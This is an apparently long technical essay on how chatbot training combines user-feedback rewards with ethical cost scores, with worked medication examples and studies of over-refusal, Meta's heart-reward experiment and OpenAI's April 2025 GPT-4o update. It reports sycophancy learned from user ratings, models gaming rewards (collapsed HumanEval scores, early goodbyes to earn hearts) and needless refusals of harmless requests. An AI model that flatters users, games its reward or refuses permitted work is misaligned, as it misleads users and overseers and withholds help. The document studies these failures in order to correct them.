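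The second reply stays on the safe side of the line however many times the comparison appears, but the comparison brings it closer to the line than the label alone would, leaving less room for error. A developer who counts each label only once per reply, perhaps to avoid duplicates, could still run into the problem Pandit and colleagues describe.

Their evidence on keywords doesn't depend on the counting. In one case, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply is to call a locksmith or wait. Dai and colleagues' cost model gave this harmless answer 0.80 and marked it unsafe. In another, a user asks for sensitive information from government databases, and the reply refuses, calling social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) dangerous and unethical. The same model gave that refusal 0.70, also unsafe. A policy trained on such scores would learn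 to avoid naming what it is refusing to do, making its refusals less informative.

### A classifier trained on absolute labels

Instead of using comparisons, Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,500 prompts and replies, each labelled safe or unsafe. They used the same cross-entropy loss as for a classifier that predicts hearts. They deliberately included harmless replies with alarming vocabulary, such as lessons on ethical hacking.

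They then had their own policy and Dai and colleagues' policy reply to the same 1,000 prompts, and ran both scorers on all the replies. Human experts checked the results.

| Policy that wrote the replies | Scorer | Marked safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' | Dai and colleagues' cost model | 94 | 86 |
| Dai and colleagues' | Pandit and colleagues' classifier | 786 | 714 |
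| Pandit and colleagues' | Dai and colleagues' cost model | 230 | 217 |
| Pandit and colleagues' | Pandit and colleagues' classifier | 898 | 842 |

When either scorer marked a reply safe, the experts agreed 91–94% of the time, but the scorers differed in how many safe replies they missed. Experts confirmed at least 714 safe replies from the first policy, of which the older cost model had marked at most 86 (12%) as safe.

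The gap was similar on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On the two policies' replies, the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96, close to the human judges' 0.89 and 0.92. The older cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32. Guessing would do better than 0.07, so either the model marked nearly everything unsafe or the cut-off didn't suit its scale. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, a version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of replies correctly. The keyword problem looks real, but its size is uncertain.

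However, when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, their policy became much less safe than with the full cost model. A likely reason is that comparisons indicate which of two unsafe replies is less bad, so the policy can improve while its replies are still unsafe. Pandit and colleagues got good results with a classifier, but they also changed the training objective and acknowledge that they have not separated the two effects.

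A classifier's score also measures confidence, not severity. An insult and a recipe for nerve gas get the same score if the classifier gives each a 99% probability of being unsafe. Pandit and colleagues suggest adding severity levels to the labels. Under their strict labelling rule, any information that could help a criminal is unsafe, whatever the user's reason for asking.

### AI graders that apply written rules

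Human labels are slow to replace when the rules change, but with an AI grader, a developer can edit the rules and score everything again. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, established this approach. The model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful replies, then is trained on the rewrites with supervised learning. Next, the grader compares replies, using one principle drawn at random from the list for each comparison. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) quote one version of the question, in which the grader has to choose the less harmful reply, the one a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give.

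The grader's confidence becomes the training target. If it gives the first reply an 80% chance of being less harmful, the reward model's loss is

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the first reply's score minus the second's. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$, a gap of 1.39 points. A grader that is unsure, at 50%, teaches the model to score the two replies equally.

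Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that choosing the "less harmful" reply implies a tolerance for harm, because that reply may still be harmful. Without label terms like those Dai and colleagues use, one also can't tell from the scores whether the best reply is acceptable.

A single score also doesn't show which principle a reply broke. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and sycophancy, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare pairs of replies. These models were generally more accurate on their individual principles than a single model was on overall preference. A combined set of models based on GPT-2-medium predicted human preferences slightly better than a single model based on Llama 2 7B, which is about 20 times as large. Human judges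 also preferred a chatbot trained with separate principles to one trained with a single score.

Rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, break the rules down further into statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates the probability $g_j$ that each statement is true, and the score is a weighted sum:

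$$c(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(x,y).$$

The invented example below scores the three replies to the user who stopped taking medication and feels great.

| Reply | Encourages staying off medication (weight 0.8) | Declines to discuss a question it could answer safely (weight 0.3) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheers the user on | 95% | 0% | 0.76 |
| B: warmly urges a call to the doctor | 5% | 0% | 0.04 |
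| C: refuses | 0% | 100% | 0.30 |

Developers can see why a reply got its score and change one weight without collecting new labels. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to a small set of synthetic replies in a known order of quality. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe replies and needless refusals, their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

More recent methods use a separate checklist for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a weighted list of criteria for each medical or scientific question, and a grader checked the replies against it. This approach suits ethics because the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. However, it means that a model writes more of the rules, and a checklist doesn't penalize wrongs that its writer didn't think of.

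No grader can usefully apply 84 pages to every reply, so long documents need an extra step. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, the grader receives the written policy relevant to the request. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. OpenAI says no single method can teach everything in the Model Spec, because safety limits, personality and expressing uncertainty often need different techniques. It also warns that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

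### Excessive refusal

A scorer that measures only harm favours refusing everything, as the original costs in the medication example did. The column for needless refusals in the table above corrects this by raising the cost of reply C to 0.30, above reply B's 0.04.

Excessive refusal means refusing requests that a model could safely answer. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the examples of asking how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and asking for a story about a trans person. Refusing the second request is itself wrong, because it treats a group of people as a dangerous subject.

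Bad labels and keyword-sensitive scorers both cause these errors. Fixing one kind of error can also introduce the other, as happened when *WildReward* corrected its labels for justified refusals. A developer therefore has to test for both, using pairs of prompts that look alike but call for different answers. A single accuracy figure can hide the problem if most of the test prompts are harmful.

Another approach is to change what counts as a good reply to a risky request. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced the Model Spec's refusal style with "safe completion" so that models would be more helpful and transparent near safety limits. In the medication example, this means rewarding replies like B, which take the danger seriously and still help. A scorer trained only to tell refusal from compliance would have no category for such a reply.

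### Wrongs that harm lists miss

None of Dai and colleagues' 14 categories covers flattery. An annotator might file reply A under self-harm or misinformation about safety, because it encourages someone to go without medication. But a reply that tells a user they were entirely right in a quarrel with their sister contains no crime, hatred or dangerous instructions, so it would pass as safe. Such replies also get high user rewards, so they would score well on both terms of the objective.

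Williams found a similar problem in human preference data. He used logistic regression to find the weight on each principle that best predicted which reply people preferred. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because the preferred replies tended to be more flattering than the rejected ones. With a separate model for sycophancy, a developer can set its weight to zero or make it positive. Either change slightly lowered accuracy on the dataset, but that loss is hard to interpret because people's choices in the dataset favoured flattery.

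It is easier to write a rule against flattery than to score replies against it. A grader can recognise an insult or a bomb recipe from the reply alone, but to recognise flattery it has to judge what an honest answer would have been. For example, "You did nothing wrong" is flattery only if the user did do something wrong, and the grader usually has only the user's account. A grader that is itself a sycophantic language model may make the same error as the policy and side with the user.

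Companies have added such wrongs to their rules as they became aware of them. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with example replies that acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a section, at the highest level of authority, that discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In December 2025 it introduced principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises. Each addition needs new labels or checklist items before it affects the score, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind the written rules.

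### Does "helpful, honest and harmless" hide the moral choices?

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues have a more basic objection to "helpful, honest and harmless", the ethical standard that many developers have used. They argue that it looks like an agreed goal only because it leaves the disputed questions open. Helping one person can harm another, and a reply that one community finds honest may offend another. If the standard doesn't settle these conflicts, whoever labels the data must. In an early Anthropic project, the researchers let crowdworkers interpret the terms "as they see fit". Those workers had an incentive to give the answers they thought a mostly American or Western employer wanted, so even a varied group might produce fairly uniform labels.

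The researchers who proposed the three criteria conceded that they were partly subjective and that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for defining them. That concession doesn't solve the problem, and OpenAI gives a more substantial answer. It agrees that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, and adds that greater intelligence won't determine which trade-offs a model should make. OpenAI treats this as a reason to write detailed rules. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to argue about, and the choice of which content to refuse would be left to the model. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether behaviour they dislike is a mistake or a policy.

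That is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, but a weaker one to the question of who decides. OpenAI doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level, so it tries to limit its influence by keeping the hard rules few and letting users change most of the defaults. But OpenAI still decides which rules users may change, and that is itself a moral choice. Criticism of this kind comes from different political directions. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues worry that the values of dominant groups will crowd out others, and want democratic institutions to play a larger part. Sibarium, writing for the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, scrutinises the moral views of the ethicists who shape Claude.

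Detailed rules don't remove disagreement about how to apply them. Dai and colleagues gave their annotators defined categories, written guidelines and a qualifying test, and the annotators still disagreed about safety in a third of cases.

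## Combining the scores with fixed weights or priority rules

Once each reply has a user reward and a cost, the developer must decide how to choose between replies when the two scores rank them differently. The most common method multiplies the cost by a fixed penalty weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. A priority rule first applies an ethical check, then uses the user reward to rank only the replies that pass.

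### How the weight decides which reply wins

In the medication example, reply A cheers the user on, reply B warmly urges a call to the doctor, and reply C refuses. With a penalty weight of λ they score

$$A:\; 0.9 - 0.8\lambda, \qquad B:\; 0.6 - 0.1\lambda, \qquad C:\; 0.1.$$

A and B tie when 0.7λ = 0.3, so λ is 3/7, or about 0.43. B and C tie when 0.1λ = 0.5, so λ is 5. A therefore scores highest when λ is below 0.43, B when it is between 0.43 and 5, and C when it is above 5. If the weight is too small, the policy encourages someone to stay off their medication, and if it is too large, the policy refuses to discuss the medication.

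The trained policy doesn't switch so sharply, because the KL penalty holds it near the starting model. The policy that maximises the full objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The starting model gave A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum produces these policies:

| λ | A | B | C | Expected user reward | Expected cost |
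|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3% | 96% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.11 | 0.001 |

At λ = 0.5, B has the highest score, but the policy still gives A half the time because the starting model favoured A. The expected cost is 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.43 before training. A developer who chose the weight by looking only at the scores would have made the model more harmful.

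The right range for λ also depends on the scales of both scores. If the user reward ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, both limits would be ten times as high. Other changes of scale can narrow the range as well as move it. If the user rewards come from a classifier trained on upsampled hearts, correcting them to true probabilities gives 0.075, 0.013 and 0.001. B then wins only if λ is between about 0.088 and 0.123, so the upper limit is 1.4 times the lower one, down from almost 12 times before the correction.

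The same weight also has to work for every conversation. For the user who asks whether their partner is a narcissist, the one-sided verdict had a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6 once the partner's interests were counted, and the more careful reply had a reward of 0.5 and no cost. The careful reply scores higher only if λ is above 0.67. A weight of 0.5, which would favour the right reply about medication, would still favour the one-sided verdict about the partner.

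Raising λ is often a poor remedy for a badly designed cost. The original costs assigned 0 to a refusal, so a high enough weight always made refusing the best choice. The checklist that also penalised needless refusals gave A, B and C costs of 0.76, 0.04 and 0.30. With those costs, B scores higher than A at any λ above 0.42 and C never scores higher than B, so no weight is too high for this prompt.

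A weighted sum can also fail to select a compromise, whatever the value of λ. Suppose reply B, the compromise, had a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.4. A would score highest when λ was below 1, and C when it was above 1. At exactly 1, A and C would both score 0.1 and B would score 0. As λ rose, the policy would switch directly from encouragement to refusal.

### Letting the ethical score decide first

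Taken literally, putting ethics first means always choosing the reply with the lowest cost, which in the example is the refusal. A usable priority rule therefore needs a pass mark. If replies pass with a cost of 0.2 or less, A fails, B and C pass, and B wins on user reward. Any pass mark from 0.1 to just under 0.8 gives the same result. Because only the order of the user rewards matters, a badly calibrated heart classifier doesn't change the choice here.

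The drawback is that the rule doesn't penalize harm below the pass mark. A reply with a harm score of 0.19 and a user reward of 0.61 would beat B, although it is nearly twice as harmful and only slightly more popular. The rule also treats a reply that narrowly fails the same way as a recipe for nerve gas.

Meta used an early rule of this kind to train its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It had one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. The policy received the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe reply, or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. On Meta's test data, 89% of the replies scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe replies.

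The medication example shows how much such a switch depends on the tags. Here the safety score is 1 minus the cost, so A scores 0.2, B 0.9 and C 1, and user reward replaces helpfulness. If the prompt is untagged, A wins with its user reward of 0.9 because its safety score is above the 0.15 threshold. Tagging the prompt makes only safety count, so C wins. B loses in both cases because the switch never uses both scores for replies above the threshold.

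### Mixture of Judges

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) at Meta developed a more elaborate priority rule in *The Perfect Blend*. They object that a weighted sum applies the same weights to every task. Weights of 90% for helpfulness and 10% for harmlessness may suit safe requests but lead to risky replies to dangerous ones. Their method sorts prompts into tasks and gives each task its own reward model, training settings and set of judges. The judges, which they call a Mixture of Judges, pass or fail each reply. Some are programs that compare a final answer with the correct one or run code through tests. Others are language models that check for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals.

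The reward for a reply $y$ is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if every judge passes } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\bar y$ is a baseline reply to the same prompt, such as a reference answer or one from the starting model. The upper line estimates the probability that $y$ is better than the baseline. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a single extreme score can't dominate training, and it means the same thing for every prompt.

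Suppose three replies have values of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, and the first fails a judge's check. Their rewards become 0, 0.50 and 0.27. One version of the method then subtracts the average, 0.26, which leaves −0.26, 0.24 and 0.01, so training makes the first reply less probable even though people would have liked it best. A second version discards the replies that fail and trains on the best one left. A third uses DPO on pairs, with the best passing reply as the chosen example and the worst failing reply as the rejected one.

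Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and code, engagement, and harmful requests. For comparison, they also trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against a single reward model fitted to all the data.

| Training | Engagement score | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
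| Before reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 3% | 16% |
| PPO, one combined reward | 0.81 | 3% | 12% |
| Judges, subtracting the average | 0.81 | 5% | 4% |
| Judges, best passing reply | 0.72 | 2% | 12% |
| Judges, DPO pairs | 0.79 | 1% | 24% |

The judges did not remove the trade-off between harm and refusal. The version with the fewest needless refusals gave the most unsafe replies, and the safest version refused the most. The engagement scores also warrant caution because they come from the same predictor that Xu and colleagues used to label the training data for their engagement reward model.

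The clearest benefit was in programming, where a judge can run the code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the PPO model solved 0.6% with no worked examples in the prompt, a severe case of reward hacking. The version that subtracts the average solved 76%. When the researchers removed all the judges from that version, its programming scores also fell sharply after about 180 training steps. Running a program can't show whether a reply is ethical, so a safety judge gives weaker protection. Xu and colleagues also applied their safety judge only to the harmful requests, so nothing checked the safety of replies to the prompts that used the engagement reward.

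### Gates compared with weights

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) directly tested whether a gate controls a policy better than a weight does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than solving the problem. In training runs with equal weights, a smaller model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first.

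Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points, although a lower weight should have shifted the balance towards correct answers. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The team then made the length reward conditional, so that a short response earned it only if the answer was also correct. With their own training method, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adjusting the weight also had a steadier effect once the reward was conditional.

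A chatbot can probably learn to please users more easily than it can learn to meet ethical constraints, since a warm tone is simpler to learn than how to recognize when reassurance is dangerous. This is a reason to give user reward only to replies that pass the ethical check. However, NVIDIA's gate was an exact test of a mathematical answer, while a gate based on a cost model would repeat that model's mistakes. Dai and colleagues' cost model marked the harmless reply about calling a locksmith as unsafe, so a gate based on it would give that reply no user reward, however useful it was.

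### Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the fullest test of weights with real user feedback. Han and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and used three reward models, one each to predict hearts, annotators' judgements of helpfulness, and annotators' judgements of safety.

For each prompt, the policy generated four replies and trained on the best, with a KL penalty to limit drift. A run took about 10,000 steps and lasted one to two days on 256 NVIDIA H100 chips. The team trained three versions, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on hearts. It then compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

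| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The 95% intervals run from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent although one person may send many. The aggressive version's gain is almost certainly real, but the moderate version's is less certain. The team reports no retention figures from the test, so we don't know whether the versions that earned more hearts also made people more likely to come back.

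Before the policy was trained against it, the heart model predicted changes in hearts accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. For the two versions trained on hearts, its average score rose by 18% and 33%, more than the hearts did. Both figures are within the margins of error, but over-optimisation would also make the score rise more than the hearts.

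Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary and only the gaps between scores matter. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

The researchers saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version's rate of "bye" nearly tripled. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the reward favoured closing conversations early. A developer who looks only for absurd transcripts will miss the milder form of the same behaviour.

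### Separate prompts for each reward

The weights in Meta's experiment did not work like the penalty weight in the medication example. Han and colleagues paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, so in simplified form the objective was

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big],$$

where $D_k$ is the prompt set for reward $k$. The safety model scored replies to prompts that people had written to draw out harmful content. The heart model scored replies to prompts from ordinary use of the product. No reply received both scores.

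A user who writes that they have stopped their medication and feel great isn't trying to extract anything harmful, so their message would belong with the ordinary chats. There, reply A would earn its full user reward with no safety penalty. Raising the safety weight would train the policy harder on hostile prompts, which would help ordinary users only if the training generalized to their chats. The team measured unsafe replies on a dedicated prompt set too, so the table can't show whether ordinary chats became more harmful.

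The team relied on the safety reward to offset the heart model's bias against refusals, but when a dangerous request appeared among the ordinary prompts, only the heart model's score applied. Both heart-trained versions gave slightly more unsafe replies and slightly fewer needless refusals, as one would expect from this bias, though the results have no margins of error.

Han and colleagues separated the prompts because they found that safety and hearts tended to conflict, and that a reward model worked best on prompts like those it had learned from. A safety model trained on hostile requests may give unreliable scores to a conversation about grief. A better solution is to train an ethical scorer on ordinary conversations as well, and apply it to every reply that can earn a user reward.

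To fix the goodbyes, they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This should allow "bye" at the natural end of a conversation and block it elsewhere. They leave this for future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In Meta's experiment, the safety weight stayed at 0.3 as the weight on hearts rose, but its share of the total fell from 30% to 27% and then 23%. Han and colleagues explain the losses similarly, saying that more optimisation towards hearts left less for everything else. Adding a signal therefore weakens the others even if their weights stay the same. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o on a much larger scale.

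OpenAI says it tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into a single model, and evaluates that model before release. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward and that the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift towards agreeable replies.

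Suppose, for example, that the existing rewards score an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.08 towards flattery. A developer who tests the changes one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the honest reply still leads by 0.12 each time. With all three changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.04.

OpenAI's tests of the combined model missed the problem as well. Its automated behaviour evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that governed releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. The small number of people who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more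 thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, whether it earns them by being useful or by flattering people.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch, which it now says was the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

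OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure this. Long-term satisfaction is hard to turn into a reward for a single reply, and some people stay satisfied with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

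OpenAI has since added a signal that works in the opposite direction. Its *GPT-5 system card* lists less sycophancy among the model's improvements. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward in training. This is the kind of explicit ethical term that the April update lacked, but it still depends on the scorer's ability to recognise flattery.

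Testing has changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* adds two subjects to the safety review before release: unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions or mania. For the *GPT-5.5 system card*, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method shows how a model behaves in typical use without exposing anyone to it or asking whether users liked the reply.

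Training can still reward behavior unintentionally. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Training had rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies happened to mention such creatures. The model then mentioned them more often, and supervised training on its own replies reinforced the habit. OpenAI writes that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". Sycophancy is harder to count than mentions of goblins.

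### Setting the weights in practice

A developer who uses a weighted sum should first put the scores on a common scale, usually by subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If A, B and C are the only replies in the sample, rescaling both scores makes B win for weights between 0.46 and 5.4 with the original user rewards, and between 0.97 and 1.36 with the corrected ones. A weight of 1 now works in both cases, but only just in the second, where rescaling moved the narrow range without widening it.

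The training signal also depends on whether developers rescale rewards before or after adding them. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of replies to each prompt and rescales their rewards within the group. If a developer adds two pass/fail rewards together first, a reply that beats another on both rewards gets a training signal of 0.71, the same as if it had won on only one. Liu, Dong and colleagues rescale each reward separately before adding them, which gives 1.41 for winning on both and 0.71 for winning on one. When they trained a small model to use software tools, this raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to 81% and accuracy from 30% to 33%. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to act as a judge, uses this procedure as its base algorithm.

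Rescaling an ethical penalty within each group is risky because it discards severity. In a group of two, replies with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02 end up exactly as far apart as replies with penalties of 0 and 0.9, so the policy would learn as much from a trivial difference as from a serious one. Rescaling by the spread of penalties across the whole training set avoids this.

The next step is a sweep, which means trying a range of weights and comparing the results. Han and colleagues found even a simple sweep useful for limiting over-optimisation. Full training runs are expensive, but a reply's scores don't depend on the weight λ, so a developer can compare weights before training anything. The developer has the starting model write several replies to each of a few thousand prompts, stores their scores, and finds which reply to each prompt has the highest combined score under each of 20 weights.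 It is sensible to space the weights by multiples, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, because the useful order of magnitude isn't known in advance.

Only the most promising weights then need full training runs. The developer should compare those runs on unsafe replies, needless refusals and sycophancy, using tests that were not used in the reward and that cover both ordinary and hostile conversations. The runs' total rewards are not comparable, because each run weights the scores differently.

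Every weight needs checking again when a signal is added, partly because each existing signal now makes up a smaller share of the total reward. The new signal may also overlap with an old one. Hearts and thumbs up both reward a cheerful tone, so using them together counts that tone twice. Adding a signal also changes the effect of the KL penalty, since a larger total reward lets the policy move further from the starting model. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient β.

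The check can start with the stored replies. The developer adds the new scores, counts how many prompts now have a different winner, and reads a sample of those replies, starting with the ones whose cost went up. Even if few winners change, the combined reward needs its own full training run, because the policy will learn to write replies that the starting model never produced.

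## Setting a limit on harm instead of a weight

A penalty weight is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the scales of the scores and on the other signals in the objective. Developers can instead decide how much harm is acceptable and let training find the weight that keeps the model within that limit.

### The best policy within a limit

Let $d$ be the highest expected cost that the developer will accept. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, the problem is

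$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

In the medication example, reply A (cheering the user on) has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, reply B (urging a call to the doctor) has 0.6 and 0.1, and reply C (refusing) has 0.1 and 0. Suppose the limit is 0.2. A policy that always gives A breaks it. One that always gives B has a cost of only 0.1, so it can earn more reward by giving A occasionally. If it gives A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, its expected cost is

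$$0.8a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.7a,$$

which reaches 0.2 when $a$ is 1/7. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 1/7 + 0.6 × 6/7, or about 0.64, compared with 0.60 for always giving B. Mixing A with C would allow A a quarter of the time but earn only 0.30.

So the best policy under this limit encourages one user in seven to stay off their medication. Training raises harm all the way to the limit whenever extra harm earns extra reward. A developer who finds this rate unacceptable has to lower the limit, and at 0.1 the best policy always gives B.

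### How the multiplier finds its value

The standard way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For each policy, we choose the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy is within the limit, $\lambda = 0$ minimises $L$, which then equals the expected reward. Maximising this smallest value over all policies therefore gives the same answer as the original problem.

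The order of the two steps can also change, provided that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the inner problem is the familiar weighted sum of reward and cost. The limit only adds a rule for choosing $\lambda$. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $d - \mathbb{E}[c]$, and taking a step of size $\eta$ downhill gives the update

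$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)\big).$$

Training raises the weight when the policy is over the limit and lowers it when the policy is under. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier.

In the example, the solution is $\lambda = 3/7$. At this value A and B have the same weighted sum, so only the limit determines their proportions. $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the best expected reward increases as the limit is raised, so raising the limit by 0.1 would increase that reward by 0.1 × 3/7, or about 0.043.

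Reaching that value is harder. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the policy gives the highest-scoring reply in each round.

| Round | $\lambda$ at the start | Reply | Cost | $\lambda$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | A | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 3–6 | 0.60, falling by 0.05 a round | B | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.40 | A | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 8–13 | 0.70, falling by 0.05 a round | B | 0.1 | 0.40 |
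| 14 | 0.40 | A | 0.8 | 0.70 |

After the start-up phase, the policy repeats a cycle of one round of A and six rounds of B. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.2, but no single round has that cost. A developer who stopped training at a random point in the cycle would have a one-in-seven chance of releasing a model that always gives A. A smaller step narrows the swings in $\lambda$ but lengthens the start-up phase. With a step of 0.05, the policy would give A for the first 15 rounds.

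The KL penalty helps because it makes the best policy change gradually with $\lambda$. With the starting model from the earlier example and β = 0.1, the same update brings $\lambda$ to about 0.755, where the policy gives A 14% of the time, B 85% and C 1%. The multiplier is higher than 3/7 because it must also offset the starting model's preference for A.

That calculation assumes that training finds the best policy before each change in $\lambda$. Real training takes only a few steps between changes, so the policy and the multiplier keep changing in response to each other. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that methods of this kind lack a guarantee that the last policy converges, even in idealised cases, and proposes a modified update with such a guarantee. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*,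 Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the multiplier bounded and prove convergence for a related method, but the language model in their test had only 70 million parameters.

### Charging only for the excess

Another way to avoid the cycle is to keep the weight fixed but apply it only to cost above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\max\big(0,\,\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big).$$

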